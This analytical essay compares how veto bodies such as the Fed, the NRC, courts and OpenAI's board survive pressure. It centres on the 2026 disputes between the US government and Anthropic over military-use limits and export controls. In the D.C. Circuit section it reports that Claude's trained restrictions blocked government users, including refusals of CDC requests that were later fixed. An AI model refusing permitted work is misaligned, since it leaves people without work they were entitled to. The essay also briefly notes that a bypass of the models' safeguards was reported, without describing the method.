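Still, concern about markets probably strengthened that resistance. Former Fed chairs and Treasury secretaries asked the Supreme Court to keep Cook in office, and Jamie Dimon, who runs the largest US bank, publicly defended the Fed's independence. Roberts wrote in *Cook* that the Court would not "sow doubt" about the status of one of the world's most important financial institutions. The justices clearly considered the economic consequences as well as the history.

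Hanson had no comparable support. The companies the NRC regulates wanted faster approvals, and environmental groups disagree about nuclear power. Democratic senators protested, but the president didn't need their votes. A weaker safety review also has no immediate visible consequences. If the NRC misses a flaw in a reactor, the public may not find out for decades, whereas bond traders can react to a threat against the Fed within seconds.

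The different outcomes were partly due to the law, not only to the agencies' defenders. By May 2025 the Supreme Court had already separated the Fed from other agencies, and Cook would probably have lost her seat without an injunction. But the law did not make Pirro abandon the case against Powell after she had promised to appeal. Tillis could bring that about only because Trump wanted Warsh confirmed and needed the Senate to do it.

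An AI veto body would look more like the NRC than the Fed. If a president dismissed an official who was blocking a profitable model, the developer's shares would probably rise, so the market reaction would encourage such dismissals. The body would need defenders that could lose money if an unsafe model were released, such as insurers that would have to pay for an accident or banks that fear AI-assisted hacking. Requiring the body's approval in their own contracts would help, because these companies would then lose something as soon as a president weakened it.

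## The US government and frontier AI models, February to July 2026

In early 2026 no US agency licensed AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so people who wanted to restrict a frontier model had to use existing powers. In February Anthropic relied on a contract to veto two military uses of its AI model, Claude. In May President Trump cancelled an order on reviewing models before release, and in June he signed a weaker one. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its own veto, using export controls against two of Anthropic's newest models.

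### Anthropic's two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. For a long time the Pentagon did not object. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

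In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic therefore had a weak veto over some uses of its model. It could not see how the military used Claude or switch the model off once it was installed on military systems, so the limits worked only if the Pentagon kept to the contract. The limits also applied only to Claude, and on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

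Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

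The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A defence contractor that used Claude only for its customer service chatbot would have had to give up either Claude or its military business. Like Brazil's Supreme Court in its dispute with X, Hegseth was trying to apply pressure through third parties, in this case Anthropic's customers.

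Agencies began to comply the same day. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what might happen to them if they stayed, and the company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Judge Lin's injunction

The Pentagon formalized the designation in two letters dated 3 March, each based on a different law. Section 3252 of the US military code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of the procurement code, which Congress passed in 2018, covers government information technology more broadly. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and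 Supply Chain Risks*, attributes the courts' different results partly to the difference between the laws.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. The case was about whether it could go further and punish the company.

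Lin concluded that the government had probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the designation probably did not fit the law, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. Anthropic's open insistence on contract limits did not suggest that it would sabotage one. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic no chance to respond, and there was no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, which the law requires it to do.

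The government had argued that the two social media posts had no legal force and so caused no irreparable harm, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Its lawyers also told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). That restriction was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. Although the government would not defend the broader threat in court, it still did damage, because customers had already begun to leave in response to the announcement.

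According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin delayed her order for seven days so the government could seek an emergency stay from a higher court. The government appealed but did not request an emergency stay.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. By then the Pentagon had largely given up its argument that Anthropic could access the Pentagon's systems through a back door. The government had also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using it. Whittington's theory predicts that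 governments will spare an institution they find useful, but the government attacked Anthropic while continuing to use its products.

### The government's case and the ruling in Washington

In his memo, Michael described an AI model as a black box and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

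The evidence before Lin gave much of this little support. Anthropic could not access or change a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version before anyone used it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation. But the worry behind the memo was reasonable. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Commanders need to know in advance what a tool will do, and they may not have time to call the supplier.

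The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to this worry. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending, because it did not want to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which work without any back door. He noted that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The main example the government gave in San Francisco was that Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

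The wording of section 4713 also helped the government, because it covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a system, whereas section 3252 requires an "adversary". Katsas decided that manipulating meant skilfully controlling something, with no bad motive needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce a contract limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, makes the same complaint. If the ruling stands, suppliers have a strong reason to leave safety limits out of defence contracts.

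The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, while Katsas thought it was responding to the rejected contract term. The timing partly supports Katsas, because on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term. However, press coverage of the dispute had begun in January, and a contract dispute does not explain why the punishment was so broad. As Lin pointed out, Trump's order would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

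Neither ruling gives much protection to the refusal itself. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticize the government, so a company that had refused quietly would have had a weaker case. This gives private veto holders another reason to explain their refusals publicly. But the publicity also angered the Pentagon, and Anthropic might have kept the contract longer if it had said less.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. For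 now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on dealing with the company. Anthropic's refusal limits how the Pentagon can use Claude but doesn't affect its use of other companies' models.

### An order cancelled hours before its signing

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, because hackers could have used it to attack hospitals or banks. It shared the model with the government and a small group of companies. According to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), the White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would set up a more regular process.

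Trump was due to sign it in front of AI executives on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on planes to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order, most of which concerned the government's own defences against cyberattacks. One section invited developers to ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model" under a classified test led by the NSA. Developers could then give the government and selected "trusted partners" access for up to 90 days before public release to find and fix vulnerabilities. The draft expressly ruled out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

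The review was not a safety veto, because a developer could skip it, or take part, learn of a dangerous flaw and release the model anyway. Even so, companies that took part would have released their models later than competitors that didn't, and officials could have favoured some firms when choosing trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubt that the Commerce Department's testing centre had enough staff, since developers had recently released six models in three months. They supported the order despite these problems. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported it, although technology companies had pushed to shorten the 90 days to 14 (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

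### Disputed phone calls

The best-supported account is that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called Trump that Thursday morning. Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. The night before the signing, he began to argue that voluntary review could become a licensing system, or that a later government could make the review mandatory. One official told reporters that Sacks made the call "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order.

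The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called Trump and helped to persuade him. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, also credited all three men. Musk wrote on X that this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only after the order was called off.

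Both men were developing advanced models and had reasons to play down their influence. But the reports against them came from unnamed sources, who may have been the same people in each report or may have wanted to shift blame within a divided White House. Both men dispute only when a conversation took place, so phone records could settle the matter. Without those records, Sacks's part is fairly well established, but the parts the other two played remain uncertain.

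The order's supporters had no time to respond. The FTC's defenders had months in 1980 because its opponents had to work through Congress, whereas Sacks had to persuade only Trump and may have done so in a single call. The order also had supporters in Trump's party. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had just urged him to require testing before release. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Such support can influence legislators who need votes, but it does little to counter private lobbying that nobody else knows about.

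### What Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed a new version 12 days later. It was still voluntary, but it cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The access period also seems to be measured from a different point. The draft counted back from public release, while the signed order lets developers offer the government a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners.

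The lobbying delayed and shortened the review but did not prevent it. The companies got much of what they had asked for, and the government gained no power to stop a release. Trump or a later president could also revoke the signed order without asking Congress. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order, which required AI companies to share safety test results with the government.

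Sacks had opposed pre-release approval as "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos away from the public. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an orderly process the government would panic at the next scare and probably overreach. Less than three weeks later, the government issued a mandatory order. The voluntary process existed by then, at least on paper, but it did not prevent the kind of reaction they had feared.

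### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and switched off both models for everyone.

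The stop order was very effective. Anthropic, an American company that could face heavy penalties for breaking export law, did more than the letter required, whereas X had defied Brazil's Supreme Court for weeks.

The legal basis was much less secure. Lutnick cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown found several problems with this:

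- The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or its source code.
- In three published opinions since 2009, it had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to such access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it.
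- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. But US law exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies justify their actions in court. Lin had relied on that act against the Pentagon. The department also did not have to hold a hearing or publish its findings first, and the public learned about the supposed danger mainly from news reports.

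According to those reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With it, users could have made the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to Sobhan, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

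### Security measure or political leverage?

There is good evidence that officials were worried about security. Mayer Brown is sceptical about the law but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern a factual basis. The first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which makes sense if the aim was to keep the model from attackers. OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

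Several facts support the view that the government used the order as political leverage. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in two courts, and in February Trump had threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it. The government gave Anthropic an order but sent OpenAI only a request in June. In May, Kahn reported that officials had scrutinized access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less closely than access to Mythos, although tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. The government withdrew the order in exchange for Anthropic's cooperation on future models, which it could not have compelled under the voluntary order of 2 June.

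Some European lawmakers complained instead that the US government could cut off their countries' access to AI with a "kill switch". They worried about depending on the United States, whatever its motive in this case.

The security explanation fits the start of the episode better than its end. If the danger justified a worldwide shutdown, one would expect the government to require proof that the safeguards now worked before lifting it, but none of the three reported conditions requires such proof from outside the company. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which makes a promise to cooperate seem little to ask in return. Most likely, officials acted out of real concern and then used the strong position this gave them. It would help to know what evidence Lutnick had on 12 June, whether anyone tested a fix before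 30 June, and whether a rival's model with the same weakness would have received the same letter.

### When the veto holder can trade the veto

Lutnick's order was a durable veto, because Anthropic obeyed it and the Commerce Department could issue another. Anthropic posed little threat to the department. But the order was not tied to the risk it was meant to prevent, since Lutnick could impose or lift it without proving whether the model was dangerous.

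This also makes such an order easy for others to influence. The president can dismiss a commerce secretary at any time, so a developer that wants an order lifted only needs to persuade the president, as Sacks did in May. A developer on worse terms with the White House might have to offer something in return, so two companies with equally dangerous models could be treated very differently.

A licensing system limits this kind of bargaining, because a refused applicant, such as Oklo at the NRC, knows what information it must supply. A stop order could similarly specify the test a model failed and the result that would end the suspension. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds for every developer, and some bills in Congress would give stop orders a statutory basis.

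Officials could not publish everything, since a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. But they could have given the details to a judge in private, as US courts already allow with classified evidence, and asked an outside laboratory to repeat the test before lifting the order. Anthropic would have benefited too, because it could have restored access to its models by proving that it had fixed the flaw, without making promises about models it had not yet built.

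## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic alongside 13 earlier confrontations. In each, someone with formal authority obstructed something that powerful people wanted, though not every case involved a safety veto.

| Body | Who could dismiss its members | Who paid | How hard its rules were to change | Who carried out the decision | Organized defenders | Outcome |
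|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | No outsider | OpenAI, which relied on investors | Hard for outsiders | OpenAI's staff | None | Board gave way in five days |
| US Supreme Court, 1937 | Congress, by impeachment | Congress | Ordinary law, two chambers | Government officials | Senators, including Democrats | Kept nine seats, gave up most vetoes over economic laws |
| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010–13 | Parliament, by changing the constitution | Parliament | Two-thirds of one chamber, which Fidesz held | Government and parliament | Opposition too small to block changes | Lost tax cases, then its independent majority |
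| ECOWAS Court | Member states jointly | Member states | Consensus | The Gambia | Lawyers, rights groups, secretariat staff | Kept its powers, but The Gambia disobeyed |
| East African Court of Justice | Member states jointly | Member states | Consensus, reached in 17 days | Community officials | Lawyers, who had no time to act | Kenya obeyed, but the court lost some powers |
| SADC Tribunal | Any one state could block appointments | Member states | Consensus | Zimbabwe | Volunteer lawyers, foreign-funded groups | Zimbabwe disobeyed, and the court ran out of judges |
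| Brazil's Supreme Court, 2024–25 | Brazil's Senate | Brazil's federal budget | Constitutional amendment | Banks, internet providers | Brazil's government | X obeyed, and US sanctions failed |
| FTC, 1980 | President, for cause | Congress, yearly | Ordinary law | No final rule to carry out | Consumer groups, unions, newspapers | Lost part of its power |
| OFHEO, 2004 | President | Two regulated companies, in sums set by Congress | Ordinary law | Fannie Mae's board | The SEC confirmed its findings | Fannie Mae paid a $400 million penalty |
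| Federal Reserve, 2025–26 | President, for cause | Its own income | Ordinary law | The Fed | Judges, a key senator, bankers | Cook kept her vote |
| NRC, 2025–26 | President, in practice at will | Mostly licence fees | Ordinary law | The NRC, by withholding licences | Few | Lost a commissioner, kept its veto |
| Turkey's central bank, 2019–21 | President | Its own income | Presidential decree | The bank | None with power over Erdoğan | Three governors lost their jobs |
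| Anthropic's military limits, 2026 | Not the Pentagon | Anthropic's customers and investors | Needed both sides' consent | The Pentagon | Industry groups, Anthropic's lawyers | Lost the contract, won some protection in court |
| Commerce Department's order, 2026 | President, at will | Congress | The department could lift it at any time | Anthropic | None needed | Anthropic obeyed, and the order ended after 18 days |

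A court can keep its power without being obeyed, as when The Gambia ignored the West African court but could not weaken it. Kenya did weaken the East African court, but then obeyed it.

Among the features in the table, the evidence is strongest for control over appointments and dismissals, followed by enforcement, the number of independent groups that must agree to a change, and organized defenders. It is weakest for funding.

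### Appointments and dismissals

In Hungary, Turkey, Southern Africa and at the NRC, the opponent could fill or empty seats largely on its own, and existing members lost their seats or their majority. Brazil's justices and the Fed's Lisa Cook also had very powerful opponents, but those opponents could not simply remove them, and the justices and Cook kept making decisions.

Protection from dismissal is not enough when an opponent can ruin the organization that a body governs, and it does not stop members from changing their own minds. Nobody could dismiss OpenAI's directors, but they still gave in within a week. The US Supreme Court justices of 1937 had life tenure, yet the Court stopped striking down economic laws.

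Statistical evidence supports the general pattern. Melton and Ginsburg's *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014) compared constitutional protections for judges, such as life terms, secure salaries and declarations of judicial independence, with how independent judges are in practice. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked in combination. That makes sense because a government that can't dismiss a judge can wait and appoint a friend, and one that must share appointments can still dismiss judges it dislikes.

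The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions checked the executive. The result for authoritarian regimes is surprising. Perhaps judges in settled democracies are fairly safe whatever the constitution says, so written rules add little. Engst and Gschwend report in *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence* that Gutmann and Voigt found that European countries with stronger legal protections tended to have less independent judges. Such correlations don't prove whether rules work. Countries may write strict rules because their judges are in danger, or because their leaders already mean to respect them.

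Legal and actual independence also differ at central banks, according to SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*. Kitco's *Trump's Fed attacks puncture veneer of central bank independence* (2025) reports that the Fed scores fairly low on legal independence, mainly because its statutes have hardly changed since 1913. Yet in 2026 the Fed did not make the interest rate cuts the president wanted.

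Many other countries have strengthened their central banks' legal protection in recent decades, and governments have often worked around it through appointments. Economists who collected governors' biographies, press coverage and expert opinions found that appointments became more politically motivated over the same period, especially after major reforms meant to keep politicians out. Inflation and financial stability were worse under political appointees, although this may be partly because governments in economic trouble are more inclined to appoint allies. Because appointments can undermine legal protection, researchers increasingly study who gets the job as well as what the law says. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, for example, examines 132 changes of governor in 28 countries.

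### Enforcement without the target's help

The Brazilian court could act through banks and internet providers, and East African officials could keep Kenya's nominees out of the regional legislature. The Gambia and Zimbabwe ignored rulings that only they could carry out. OpenAI's directors needed the cooperation of employees who were threatening to leave.

The Commerce Department's order lies somewhere in between, because Anthropic switched off its own models under threat of heavy penalties. This suggests that a veto body may not need third parties if its target believes the body can punish refusal.

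Only a handful of cases support this feature, and no large statistical study does. But the cause is easier to see here than elsewhere, because X gave in only after losing its Brazilian users.

A body gains little protection from enforcing its decisions, as Kenya's changes to the East African court show. Opponents can also apply pressure through third parties, as the US Treasury tried to do against Alexandre de Moraes and Pete Hegseth tried to do against Anthropic. Neither attempt got the decision reversed, but some of Anthropic's customers began to leave.

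### Changes that need several groups' consent

The formal difficulty of changing a body's rules predicts little about whether it will withstand an attack, as the comparison of Roosevelt and Orbán showed. The three African courts had the same consensus rule but met very different fates. It seems to matter more whether the people who must agree to a change depend on the attacker. This fits Melton and Ginsburg's finding that written protections work better alongside other checks on the executive.

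Research on how long US agencies survive offers a larger sample. In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), David Lewis describes how Congress shields some agencies from presidents by setting fixed terms and required qualifications for their heads, and by exempting the agencies from White House budget reviews or from the president's power to reorganize the government. Of the 426 federal organizations Lewis tracked from 1946 to 1997, only about 40 percent still existed in 1997, and shielded ones tended to last longer.

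An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had made agencies look far safer, since only 15 percent of those existing in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. But it missed agencies created and abolished between those dates. An agency's risk of abolition may also rise during its first years, because politicians usually learn what it does before they try to abolish it. Little early opposition to a new AI regulator would therefore be weak evidence that it will survive.

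Survival is a low standard for a veto body, since the FTC survived the fight of 1980 but lost part of its power. *The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) questions whether independent agencies are more expert, more stable and better insulated from politics than other agencies. Lewis's data end long before the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 33 full-time federal boards and commissions and describes how their legal protections, membership and norms have eroded.

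Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who study British agencies between 1985 and 2008, describe a trade-off in which a government that abolishes an agency regains control but may lose its reputation for stable and credible policy. A government that borrows heavily needs that reputation most in monetary policy, which may be one reason the Fed kept more protection than the NRC.

### Defenders with something to withhold

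Nearly every body in the table had supporters, but supporters helped most when the attacker needed something from them. Trump wanted Thom Tillis's vote to confirm a new Fed chairman, and Roosevelt needed Democratic senators to pass his bill. The SADC Tribunal's supporters won arguments for years but could not appoint judges.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because defenders may choose to support bodies that already seem likely to win. Their support also isn't always enough. Congress narrowed the FTC's authority even though consumer groups, newspapers and a president backed the agency.

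### Do voters punish attacks on courts?

Many theories of judicial independence assume that voters will punish politicians who attack a respected court. Driscoll and Nelson tested this in two experiments in *The Costs of Court Curbing* (2023). They had 2,000 Americans read about a fictional senator in August 2021. Some read that the senator wanted to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on issues such as abortion, and others read that the senator opposed this plan. A third group read only that the senator had praised the Court.

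Driscoll and Nelson combined approval, willingness to campaign and voting intention into a support score from 0 to 1. When people did not know the senator's party, backing the plan lowered the score by 0.14 compared with opposing it. People also divided an imaginary $1,000 between the senator, the challenger and a different race. Without party labels, the senator who backed the plan received $132 less, and the challenger gained almost the same amount. When the senator belonged to the respondent's own party, the loss was $104, but only $29 of it went to the challenger, so people showed displeasure with their own party while doing little to help it lose.

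The second experiment asked 1,000 people to choose between candidates who also differed in party and policy. In general elections, attacking the Court reduced a candidate's chances by about 4 percentage points, while sharing the respondent's party raised them by about 25. The penalty was 15 points among the third of respondents who respected the Court most, and there was no measurable penalty among the rest. Four points could decide a close race, but many politicians win by far more.

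Engst and Gschwend got more encouraging results from 11,352 people in nine European countries. Each person chose six times between two packages of judicial reforms. People were 3 points less likely to choose a package that made judges seek parliament's approval every three years than one that gave the court more staff. Against the same baseline, they were 7 points less likely to choose one that let three-quarters of parliament override a ruling. The least popular idea was for the government to appoint half the judges, which even people whose politics were close to the government's tended to reject.

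This commitment was weaker in polarized countries such as Hungary and Poland than in Germany or Sweden. The judges' warnings had more effect where people trusted their courts. Both patterns are plausible, but the evidence comes from only nine countries.

Bartels and Johnston are much more pessimistic in *Curbing the Court* (2020), where they argue that Americans try to limit the Supreme Court when it gets in the way of their political aims. In two national experiments, they found that people who disagreed with a ruling became more willing to curb the Court, and that polarization made this effect considerably larger. Disagreement also increased support for narrow restrictions more than for broad ones. This is worrying for a safety veto because an opponent may only need to exempt one class of models from it.

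These studies' results differ partly because their respondents faced different questions. Engst and Gschwend's respondents could protect a court without voting against their party. Driscoll and Nelson's respondents sometimes had to give up a candidate they liked, and Bartels and Johnston presented people with a controversial ruling, as a real dispute would. Most people probably dislike attacks on courts in principle, but few will give up much to stop one. In the European experiment, every package also came with a warning from the judges that it threatened their independence, even when the reform was extra staff, which must have puzzled some respondents.

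An AI regulator would probably get less protection than a court. In a 2019 experiment with 1,586 Americans, Driscoll and Nelson (2023), in *Are courts “different?”*, compared a senator who wanted to rename a post office with senators who wanted to take powers from the Department of Education or the Supreme Court. Average support on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.52 for renaming the post office, 0.45 for restricting the department and 0.39 for restricting the Court. There was no extra penalty for restricting the Court in how people said they would vote.

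Politicians can reduce even these modest penalties. Nelson and Driscoll found that court packing provokes less backlash when politicians describe it in apolitical terms, as Roosevelt did when he talked about the judges' workload. An article in Lawfare describes "court-baiting", in which leaders adopt popular but probably illegal policies and then blame the courts for blocking them. An AI developer could do something similar by building a popular medical service on a model it expects a regulator to reject.

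The public is also little help once an opponent has taken over a body. In *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) concluded from experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland that courts can make defiance politically damaging only if people already regard them as independent.

### Funding

Money was central to the attacks on the FTC and OFHEO, but not to most of the others. Christopher Hanson lost his seat at the NRC even though fees fund the agency. The Fed also has its own income, but so did Turkey's central bank, and that did not protect it. Melton and Ginsburg's results also give no evidence that protecting judges' salaries makes them more independent in practice.

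Some evidence points the other way. British ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, whether or not those agencies met their targets. Financial autonomy partly protected some agencies. Funding may also matter more than these cases suggest, because a regulator that loses a tenth of its staff every year can become ineffective without a confrontation that historians would notice.

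### What 14 cases cannot establish

There are too few cases to separate the effects of the five features in the table. Even if each feature were a simple yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, more than twice the number of cases. The features also tend to occur together. The Fed had legal protection, its own income and influential defenders, so we cannot tell from its survival how much each contributed. Several outcomes are also provisional, since Cook could still lose her seat and the D.C. Circuit may reconsider Anthropic's case.

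Famous confrontations are also a poor sample of the cases that called for a veto, because they leave out the bodies that gave in quietly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 veto bodies each have a good reason to block a powerful opponent's plan. Seventy approve it quietly because they expect retaliation. Of the 30 that refuse, 15 prevail. A historian who studies only the open fights will find that half of the vetoes worked, although only 15 of the 100 bodies blocked the plan they should have.

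Studying only the vetoes that were issued can hide the benefit of removal protection. If unprotected officials refuse only when they expect to win, their few vetoes will look as durable as those of protected officials, who can take on harder cases. The best remedy is to look for decisions where the evidence warranted a refusal but none came, as *Pushing boundaries* did with German laws. For AI, that would require a record of what the veto body knew when it approved each model.

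### How AI differs from courts, banks and reactors

AI developers work much faster than most of the institutions in the table. They can release several models within months, while a reactor licence can take years. A court can restore a judge's job after a year of litigation, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. An opponent may therefore need to disable an AI veto body for only a few days.

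AI veto bodies would also find it harder to explain themselves. Powell could publish his side of the dispute with the Justice Department in a short statement. A regulator that has found a way to make a model write cyberweapons cannot publish the method, so its supporters may have to defend its decision without having seen the most important evidence. Developers can exploit this by claiming that the danger is imaginary.

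The regulator may also need the developer's help to understand the danger. Judges can read a tax law, but relatively few people can evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. OpenAI's directors depended on evidence from two executives, who both then signed the letter demanding that the directors resign.

A reactor cannot move to another country after a regulator refuses it a licence, but an AI company can rent computing power abroad, and AI researchers can change employers within days. Large data centres are harder to move than people, so their owners are more promising enforcers than the developer's own staff. But a veto that covers only one country may just change where a company trains its model.

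National security claims can support or undermine a veto. They let the Commerce Department stop two Anthropic models without a hearing, and they made judges reluctant to interfere with the Pentagon's punishment of the same company. A government that wants a model for its own military could use such claims to override a safety body and withhold its reasons. Central bankers rarely face that problem because interest rates are public.

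### When a durable veto is wrong

The strongest objection to protections against pressure is that they also protect mistakes. A body that a reckless company can't remove may be just as hard to remove when it is incompetent, corrupt or under an industry's control. Examples from the cases include the FTC's flawed plan for children's advertising, the old NRC's slow licensing and the concentration of power in Moraes's hands.

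For AI, an unjustified stop could do a lot of harm. People might wait longer for a useful medicine, or a less careful developer might overtake the one that obeyed. Supporters of a veto can answer that a delay is usually reversible, whereas the release of a dangerous model may not be. This is a good reason to accept some mistaken stops, but it gets weaker as the stop gets longer.

A narrow scope would limit the damage. A body that can stop a model only for specified dangers, such as helping to make biological weapons, cannot use its power to settle arguments about jobs or political bias. It would also make fewer enemies than the FTC did. However, OFHEO's success with Fannie Mae's accounts did not prevent the company's collapse. A narrow AI body could similarly miss a danger that nobody listed in advance.

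Time limits press the body to justify itself. An order could expire after 60 days unless the members renewed it with new evidence. But an opponent could end the order by emptying the seats, much as Zimbabwe stopped the SADC Tribunal by blocking appointments. The order should stay in force if vacancies prevent a vote, perhaps until a court can review it.

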